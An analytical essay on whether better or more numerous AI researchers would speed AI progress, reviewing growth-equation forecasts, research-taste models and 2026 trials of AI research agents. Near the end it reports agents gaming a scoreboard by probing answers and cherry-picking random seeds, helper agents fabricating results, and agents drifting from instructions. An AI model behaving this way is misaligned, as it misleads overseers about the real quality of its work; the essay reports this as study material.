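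If computing were free and unlimited, three very good researchers could run ten experiments each and get six insights, the same as two superstars. A superstar would then be worth only 1.5 times the salary of a very good researcher.

The example assumes that two people choose experiments no better than one. If they notice different problems with a proposal, they could discuss all the options first and pick a better ten. A company might then get its third insight by having good researchers argue, without hiring a star. In the example, a star's value also depends on how many stars the company already has. Once one star has chosen the ten experiments, a second may add little.

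High pay can reflect other things too. Epoch AI notes that leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many also manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize may pay a lot for a slight advantage, or may simply overestimate how much individual researchers matter. The best researchers may still be much better than the rest, but pay is a poor way to find out, and Epoch AI knows of no good measure of researcher quality to use instead.

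### Is one exceptional strength enough?

Epoch AI also mentions that if research needs several skills whose effects multiply, differences between researchers will be large. Shockley used this to explain why some scientists publish so much. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *AI research is a max-performance domain*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks someone can be among the best in the world by being exceptional at one part of the job, such as training the best model or creating a widely used benchmark, and poor at the others. He has known "game-changing" researchers who gave horrendous presentations, and a top one who probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview.

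The two views can rank the same people differently. Suppose one researcher scores 10, 1 and 1 on three skills, and another scores 4 on all three. The second is far better if skills multiply (64 to 10), but the first is better if only the best skill counts (10 to 4). A company that screens applicants for weaknesses would choose the second, which is why Wei thinks interviews are especially useless in AI research.

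Wei's examples are all people who succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many others had one great strength and failed because of their weaknesses. Those who succeeded probably also had colleagues who made up for what they lacked. A researcher who can't code well still needs somebody to write the program. Skills may therefore multiply within a project even if no single member needs all of them, as with Hoff and Faggin's microprocessor.

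Wei also judges researchers by their best five works rather than their average, so someone can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed. This works well when failed projects use few resources. A company that can run only ten large experiments at a time can't easily allow one person tens of failures a year at that scale, however good the rare success might be. It has to consider how often a researcher is right as well as how good their best result is.

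## Better AI researchers or more of them in forecasting models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways an artificial mind could outdo human ones. It could do the same thinking much faster, it could consist of many minds working together, or it could think better. A company with one excellent AI researcher could run thousands of copies of it, which a laboratory can't do with its best human researcher. But computing power used to run more copies can't also be used to train a better one, so forecasters still have to decide how much better researchers would contribute compared with more of them. They base this decision heavily on beliefs about human researchers.

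### The growth equation

Many of these forecasts start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, applies it to AI. Apart from a constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computing. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves, and λ determines how much extra researchers help. λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

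With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times as fast. But if better researchers make every experiment worth 3.7 times as much, progress is 3.7 times as fast. To get the same effect from numbers, a company would need 3.7², or about 14, times as many researchers. The lower λ is, the more quality is worth:

| λ | Speed-up from 100 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers that matches a 3.7-fold gain in quality |
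|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 78-fold |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14-fold |
| 0.7 | 25 | 6.5-fold |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7-fold |

The equation also shows when automated research would accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β. Forecasters call this acceleration without extra hardware a software intelligence explosion.

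We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from history. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1 and puts AI research on the borderline. This calculation doesn't use any information about how much researchers differ.

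### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in December 2025, has a separate term for quality called research taste, which means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour (with a λ of about 0.5) and computing power. Computing power therefore limits how much extra coders can add, while better taste makes every experiment more valuable. The forecasters' 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is twofold to about 200-fold. At the bottom of that range, no number of coders could match a 3.7-fold improvement in taste.

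They assume that taste is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has taste 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of log taste is ln 3.7 divided by 3.1, or 0.42. This is close to the 0.46 that Sinatra and colleagues found for physicists' Q, although Q measures citations per paper, not the value of experiments. The tail of this distribution is not heavy, since the top 1% of researchers would produce only about 3% of the total value if everyone ran the same number of experiments.

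Taste matters so much in this forecast because AI systems keep improving after passing the best human. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the forecasters assume that AI systems gain about the same number of standard deviations with every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's. On a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that good, so data on humans can't show whether that estimate is right. The forecasters include an upper limit on taste, but it makes little difference near the human range.

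The forecasters' evidence that each standard deviation is worth about the same comes from only 12 survey responses. They compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. A ratio well above 1 would have suggested that the best people are further ahead than they would be under a lognormal distribution. The forecasters warn against relying heavily on such a small survey.

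### Could better taste alone cause an explosion?

The forecasters use the term "taste-only singularity" for a feedback loop in which better taste improves efficiency, greater efficiency produces AI systems with better taste, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The loop needs no extra coders or computing power, but it happens only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

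In Lifland's median case, each doubling of efficiency improves taste by about 19% and makes further progress about 24% harder. Efficiency has to grow about 16-fold for taste to double. Because difficulty grows faster than taste, each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. The median case therefore has no taste-only singularity, but 38% of his simulations do. AI could still improve quickly without one, because companies would keep adding computing power. In the median simulation, getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about five years. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

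The result is very sensitive to how much the best humans differ from typical ones. If the ratio were about 5.3 instead of 3.7, with everything else in the median case unchanged, improvements in taste would exactly keep pace with the growing difficulty. Any higher ratio would produce a taste-only singularity. Even at 5.3, the top 1% of researchers would account for only about 4% of the total. Whether the model forecasts a taste-only singularity therefore depends on which of two fairly light-tailed distributions is closer to the truth, and the evidence is too thin to tell.

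Taste might also be harder to improve on its own than the model implies. One reader argued that taste consists of rules of thumb that people learn by running experiments, and that these rules go out of date as a field advances. If so, an AI system couldn't keep improving its taste without a steady supply of new experiments, which require computing power.

### Averaging everyone's taste

Lifland and colleagues calculate a company's overall research taste by averaging the taste of its researchers. In their model, improving AI systems replace the humans they have overtaken, starting with the weakest.

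This gives exceptional individuals very little influence. In the model's distribution, average taste is about 1.09 times that of the median researcher. If a company with 1,000 researchers lost the one at the 99.9th percentile, its taste would fall by only about 0.2%. But if that person chose every experiment, the company's taste would be 3.7, more than three times the average.

Another reader suggested that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than the average implies, because they set directions for everyone else. One of the forecasters replied that they had meant to replace the average but had run out of time. He added that the model mostly leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other.

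Giving the best researchers more influence in the model would not necessarily make it forecast faster progress. If they already decide what a company works on, the company gets much of the benefit of their taste. An AI system with typical taste would then add little, and one that matched the best human would bring a smaller improvement than the model now predicts.

### Converting quality into numbers

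Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion treats better research taste as extra researchers instead of giving it a separate term. They estimate how much a somewhat better researcher speeds up progress, work out how many extra researchers would have the same effect, and add that number to the workforce.

In Davidson's example of the method, a researcher who is one standard deviation better is worth three ordinary ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further standard deviation also speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. Researchers would have to be about 5.7 standard deviations better to make progress ten times as fast, an improvement equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers.

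Davidson accepts that in reality no number of average people might match a genius. He also thinks it extremely unrealistic to assume that adding ordinary copies would keep helping without limit. But he hopes the two errors roughly cancel, since most of his extra "researchers" represent better thinking. This defence is reasonable as long as the conversion works the same way in both directions. If the model converts a tenfold speed-up into 500 researchers, then converts 500 researchers back into a tenfold speed-up, the figure of 500 doesn't have to be realistic. The conversion causes problems if the model also limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, because the limit would then apply to improvements in quality, which need no extra workers.

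To check how much researcher quality matters, Davidson used a survey of AI researchers from *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. He first used an estimate that a staff of top researchers would make a laboratory 2.5 times as productive. A commenter pointed out that this was the gain from replacing a real laboratory's staff, and that the gain from replacing a hypothetical staff of median researchers was 6.25. A real laboratory has less to gain because it already has some excellent people, who may choose much of what the others do. Davidson switched to 6.25 because improving an AI system improves every copy at once, as if a whole staff of median researchers had become excellent.

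The two figures imply that a real laboratory is 2.5 times as productive as one staffed only by median researchers. Simply averaging researchers' taste in the AI Futures Model gives a ratio of only 1.09. If 2.5 is right, the best researchers have much more influence than their share of the staff would suggest. But 6.25 is exactly 2.5 squared, so someone may have calculated one figure from the other. That would make the best researchers' influence an assumption rather than a finding.

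The correction raised Davidson's estimate of how much AI trained on ten times the effective compute would speed up research, counting quality alone, from 1.5 times to 2.2 times. His model with Houlden implies 4 times. The median case of the AI Futures Model implies about 1.8 times, through taste alone, while ideas become about 2.1 times as hard to find. Measured against that 2.1, a speedup of 1.8 is too low for research to accelerate, 2.2 is barely enough and 4 is more than enough. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models. The 2.2 may also be too low, because the estimate behind it seems to assume that some of the extra compute goes into running more copies.

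### How many researchers can work at once?

If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast, and a trillion times as many would make it a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues this is implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

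AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't necessarily make any one of them finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for the tools for doing this, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

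An example with made-up numbers illustrates the three cases he describes. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers but needs 1.2 times as much useful research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Suppose also, for simplicity, that λ is 1.

| Growth in the research effort the company can use, per doubling of efficiency | Change in the growth rate | Result |
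|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, keeping up with the number of researchers | 1.67 times as high | Explosion, as in the conventional model |
| 1.5-fold | 1.25 times as high | Slower explosion |
| 1.2-fold | No change | Steady exponential growth |

In the last case, automating research could still raise the growth rate, but it wouldn't make growth keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If he is right, we can learn little from historical estimates of λ about how many researchers can usefully work at once, because human research has rarely reached that limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this test at a large scale, his argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts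 based on enormous numbers of AI researchers, but we can't determine from it whether the limit is a thousand or a billion.

The limit applies to the number of researchers, not their quality. Trammell lists better research taste and greater variety of thought as separate ways for AI to speed up research. Copies of one system have closely related biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, since artificial networks are easier to alter than brains.

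### Bottlenecks between tasks

Trammell's limit concerns how many researchers can work together, but research can also slow down because AI can't do some of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who developed the burden-of-knowledge argument (not Charles Jones, who proposed the growth equation), models research as a set of tasks that people or machines perform. His results depend on the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

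In his main example, the tasks combine like steps done one after another. Machines, from computers to microscopes, account for a third of spending and, in this case, a third of the time. If they suddenly became infinitely good at their existing tasks, a project would take a third less time, so research would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also move its machine budget to the human tasks, which would then have 1.5 times as much money and go 1.5 times as fast. Together, these changes would make research 1.5², or 2.25, times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, research would go just 1.44 times as fast.

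The speed-up is much larger if machines also take over human tasks:

| Share of current human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up with unlimited machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

These are initial speed-ups for a fixed research budget. They may shrink later as ideas get harder to find.

Jones supports his choice of example with a 2019 study he wrote with Ahmadpoor, which examined how people's contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The typical field behaved much like his example. The study is indirect evidence about AI because it compared people, not machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

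In this model, it makes no difference whether machines are productive because they are brilliant or because there are millions of them. Neither can speed research up tenfold unless AI also takes over more than half of the human tasks. Jones accepts that a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics. AI research involves less physical work than drug development, but it still needs experiments.

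Jones's approach and the AI Futures Model differ mainly in how choosing experiments affects the rest of the research. If choosing experiments were one more task in Jones's example, taking a tenth of the time and money, becoming infinitely good at it would make research only about 1.23 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, becoming three times as good at it makes research three times as fast. Jones's approach suits tasks such as writing code, where doing one step faster leaves the others unchanged. It seems less suitable for choosing experiments, because a researcher who thinks of a better experiment can make much of the other work unnecessary. But even the best choice of experiment can't speed up a project if all the useful experiments take a year.

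### Feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues consider the number and quality of AI researchers together by asking how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. Progress can accelerate without additional human researchers or computing if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, λ/β, which they put at 1. The second is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and the third is how strongly AI capabilities respond to greater efficiency.

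They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Historical data suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scored 16 points lower. At the time of that release, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is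 very likely too high.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last four points, each would have brought an increase of about 41%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably getting stronger, and they don't rule out acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the most uncertain link to be the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress.

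The paper also gives a way to convert the quality of AI researchers into an equivalent number of them. It uses older estimates, which imply that a one-point improvement in an AI researcher is worth about 16–35% more computing power for running AI researchers. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running them. At the high estimate, a company would need to spend just over half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, while at the low estimate even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The share is probably still small, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

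Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work, but one of their examples suggests why it may matter. If training involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. But the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates came from a new architecture, the transformer. If AI can't find the next architecture that brings such a gain, it could produce a burst of smaller improvements before progress slows.

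### Which forecasts depend on a heavy tail?

None of these models requires a few people to be responsible for most scientific progress. Jones's speed-ups and the condition that λ must exceed β would be the same if every human researcher were equally good. Trammell's three cases depend on coordination. Cunningham and colleagues' model depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research, whether AI does this by having ideas or by writing code.

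The AI Futures Model and, to a large extent, Davidson and Houlden's model depend on how much more a better researcher achieves. Differences among top human researchers serve as evidence of how much more an AI better than any human would achieve. A larger gap between the best and the typical researcher makes progress faster once AI has passed the best humans, but it can also delay the point at which AI can replace them. With λ at 0.5, it takes about 14 median researchers to match one who is 3.7 times as good, 100 to match one who is ten times as good, and 900 to match one who is 30 times as good. If only 100 can usefully work together, a company can't match the last of these by adding more median researchers and has to wait for a better AI system.

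Forecasters who used counts of papers would therefore get a very different answer. If we replaced 3.7 in the AI Futures Model with Shockley's fifty-fold difference in publication rates and left the rest of the median case alone, each doubling of taste would take about a third less time than the last, instead of 20% more. But part of the fifty-fold difference comes from luck, laboratory resources and the habit of putting the lab head's name on every paper, and an AI system wouldn't gain any of those by getting better at choosing experiments.

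## Tests of AI systems as researchers, singly and in groups

In most of the forecasts above, AI research speeds up because one system gets better or a company runs more copies of it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results. They think earlier leaps in intelligence were also social. Writing and bureaucracy, for example, let a Sumerian scribe help run a grain accounting system whose wider purpose he did not understand.

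This is close to the collective-brain account of human technology, and applying it to AI is mostly an analogy. Their more direct evidence comes from how AI models reason.

### Arguments inside one model

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another AI model marked where the working resembled a conversation. After the researchers adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a switch to a different point of view.

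Kim and colleagues then tested whether this improves the answers. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 puzzles that involve combining several numbers to reach a target. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

Doubling the accuracy is impressive, but Kim and colleagues did it with a feature they had picked out of 32,768. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening other random features. The surprise feature also made the model check its work and abandon bad approaches more often. Much of the gain may therefore come from something specific to surprise, such as noticing a mistake, rather than from conversation in general.

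Training experiments provide further evidence. When small models were rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers, their outputs began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective. Models first trained on examples written as conversations also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

However, all of these arguments take place inside one model. If a single system can supply both the proposal and the objection, that supports the prediction of one very capable AI researcher as much as the prediction of a society of them. Evans and colleagues' case also depends on the claim that many separate systems would reason better than one system arguing with itself, which these experiments don't test.

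The network scientist Petter Holme, who greatly admires Evans's work, objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. He takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with numbers. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now roughly cancel out, in which case AI agents that learned from human knowledge would get stuck where people are stuck. He stresses that nobody knows whether this is so, and that AI agents may soon stop resembling a human society at all. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. Three members of a research team at Google wrote the essay he criticises.

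### Picking the better proposal

The forecasts that depend on research taste require an estimate of how well AI systems can tell a good research idea from a bad one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

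The estimate of how well people would do came from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the confident researcher. Their scores agreed with that researcher 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest agreed about 41% of the time.

The 60% could be luck. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been roughly 40–50%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning. It improved by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score one proposal at a time.

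Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 comparisons between proposals written for different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it got only about four of the other 18 right. That is worse than guessing, and means it usually preferred the proposal that the researcher liked less. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 comparisons by 17 points. Part of the gap between AI and human taste may therefore come from the models' usually useful habit of doing exactly what the prompt asks.

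The 77% figure also makes the human judgements look more reliable than they were. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement with people outside the pair was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, that increase could be chance. The clearest improvement came from keeping only comparisons with large differences in score. The experts' lead was therefore on the easier comparisons, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research.

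### Predicting citations

AI models do much better at predicting which papers will be cited. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper cited significantly more than the other. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. Their best model chose correctly for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The model did just as well on papers published in 2025, after the period its training data covered.

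GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%. AI models do well on this test but mostly fail to recognise good research in *TASTE*, probably because the two tests measure different things. An abstract usually reports findings, whereas a proposal can only describe what researchers hope to find. A model can also predict citations from the popularity of the topic. In one example that Tong and colleagues reproduce, their model correctly favours a paper on an optimisation method, partly on the grounds that the topic will remain relevant and the paper will keep attracting citations.

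Tong and colleagues also used their judge to train a second model to propose ideas. For each paper, the second model wrote several follow-ups, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. After training, the model's ideas won more comparisons than the original model's. But if the judge favours crowded topics, this training will teach the second model to propose work on them. Such work would be cited more, but it would also be the work that other researchers were most likely to do anyway.

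### Two trials of the same AI model

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to carry out whole research projects on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work.

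They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. Nine of the project's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Both authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas.

The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the study of personas, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and then argued that no solution of that kind could exist, though it had 110 hours left. Both agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded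 by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from the same AI model. Teams of five agents had to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Several benchmarks measured each behaviour. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, combined across benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the score to zero. The agents typically tried 150 to 220 methods for each behaviour over two days. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

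For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At their usual pace, the agents would have tried about 20 methods by then. The humans submitted between one and seven ideas per behaviour and could not test and improve them, so Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

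Anthropic's announcement makes the difference look larger. It says that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. In the paper, the human figure is an average over all the human ideas, while the AI figure is an average over the best methods the agents found. The best human idea on deception closed more than half of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had earlier set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a different problem, training a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one. They measured success as

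(a − w) / (s − w)

where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and a is its accuracy when it learns from the weak model. If w were 60% and s were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of about 65%, and a score of 0.97 would mean just over 79%. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

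That score probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit as many answers as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which was correct. Others retrained a model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a full-size Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

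### Why the results differ

The first two trials used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between them can't come from the underlying model. The trials differ in several other ways:

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One, which could call on helpers | Five in parallel | Nine in parallel |
| Feedback | Written reviews | A score for every method | A score for every submission |
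| What counted | One finished paper | The best method found | The best score reached |
| Human standard | Authors who had spent months on the question | Untested ideas, from up to eight hours' work | Existing methods, adjusted for seven days |

The feedback is probably the most important difference. An agent in the second or third trial learned from each score whether it was making progress. Agents in the first trial learned from the written reviews that their papers were bad, but got much less guidance about what to try next. The reviews included the flaws that the human experts considered worst, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints.

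Chen and colleagues had also done more of the work in advance, because they chose the benchmarks and so decided what would count as a solution. Kirgis and colleagues let the agents decide what evidence would answer the question, and the agents chose datasets that were too small or too artificial.

A reliable score also lets an agent succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. If only 2% of its ideas are good, 150 attempts will include at least one good idea about 95% of the time, and the score will usually identify it. An agent that has to choose one direction and write one paper can't make up for bad ideas this way. Wen and colleagues suggest that when only results matter, automated researchers may need diversity more than taste.

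That suggestion works only when trying an idea takes little time and compute. Each method in Chen and colleagues' study took about 30 minutes to train on one chip. They expect some more serious failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, which would allow far fewer attempts. They propose training models to predict which experiments are worth running. Taste would then matter again, as it does for the company that can run only ten large experiments at a time.

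The agents' memory may have mattered too. Chen and colleagues started a fresh session for every new method and kept a written record of earlier results. In the first trial, the agents worked for days on one project and increasingly ignored their instructions, including the limit on the paper's length. The trials differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

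Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for AI research. The results are good evidence about what the agents of mid-2026 could do, but much weaker evidence about later ones.

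### Would one agent have done as well as a group?

Wen and colleagues compared two ways of organising nine agents. They either gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction to start with or let the agents choose for themselves. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave five agents different human ideas to start from. They also ran 30 searches that each started from one human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. The two teams' results may be compatible, because a vague direction leaves an agent free to find a good method, while a specific idea can lead it to waste time. In earlier development work, Wen and colleagues had found that agents did much worse with a list of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude,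 than with vague directions.

They also tested whether agents benefit from seeing one another's work. A team working on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, scored 23.3% with the shared forum and 17.1% without it. This was a single run, and the full system scored 29.4% in a similar comparison that tested the literature review. The full system's scores therefore differed by about six points between the two comparisons, as much as the drop from removing the forum. Unless the comparisons stopped at different points, that drop could easily be chance.

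All of these comparisons kept the number of agents the same. To find out whether a group is better than an individual, researchers would have to give one agent as much computing as the whole group. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, so a single agent would need ten days. It could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, which agents working at the same time can't fully do. The group would finish sooner, and one member's early mistake would be less likely to ruin the project. Which arrangement finds the better method for the same money probably depends on how much each experiment builds on the last.

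*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, compared teams of AI agents with single agents. The teams' solutions were more effective but less consistent with what people wanted. This supports Evans and colleagues' view that groups of agents can be more capable, and their concern that such groups will need institutions to keep them in check.

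Using more agents did not make the open-ended projects succeed. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol used a setting that coordinates several agents, and it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. Little money was left by the time it had a candidate worth testing properly. Separate roles did help catch false reports in the original runs. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

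The agents in each of these teams ran on the same AI model, so the teams differed from one like Hoff and Faggin's, in which each person knew something the other did not. A fairer test of the social theory would use teams of differently trained models, or of people and models.

### How similar are the agents' ideas?

Wen and colleagues measured how much their agents' ideas overlapped. They had Claude sort each idea into one of 11 families and then calculated the Shannon entropy,

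H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents all work on different families, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If eight work on one family and the ninth on another, H is only 0.5 bits, which is the same as having 1.4 equally popular approaches. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families, whereas those with assigned directions stayed more varied.

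Chen and colleagues saw even stronger convergence. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and for power-seeking behaviour 95% did. In each case, the agents followed the dominant approach in the published literature. On two other problems, though, they switched to a different technique once it began to score better.

Scores rose even though the agents converged on the standard approach. That approach may have been good for these problems, so the agents only had to refine it. The students in Derex and Boyd's experiment did worse because they copied one another, as the best remedy required two different discoveries. The benchmarks in these AI trials may not contain such a problem, so we can't tell from them what a field would lose if most of its researchers were copies of one system.

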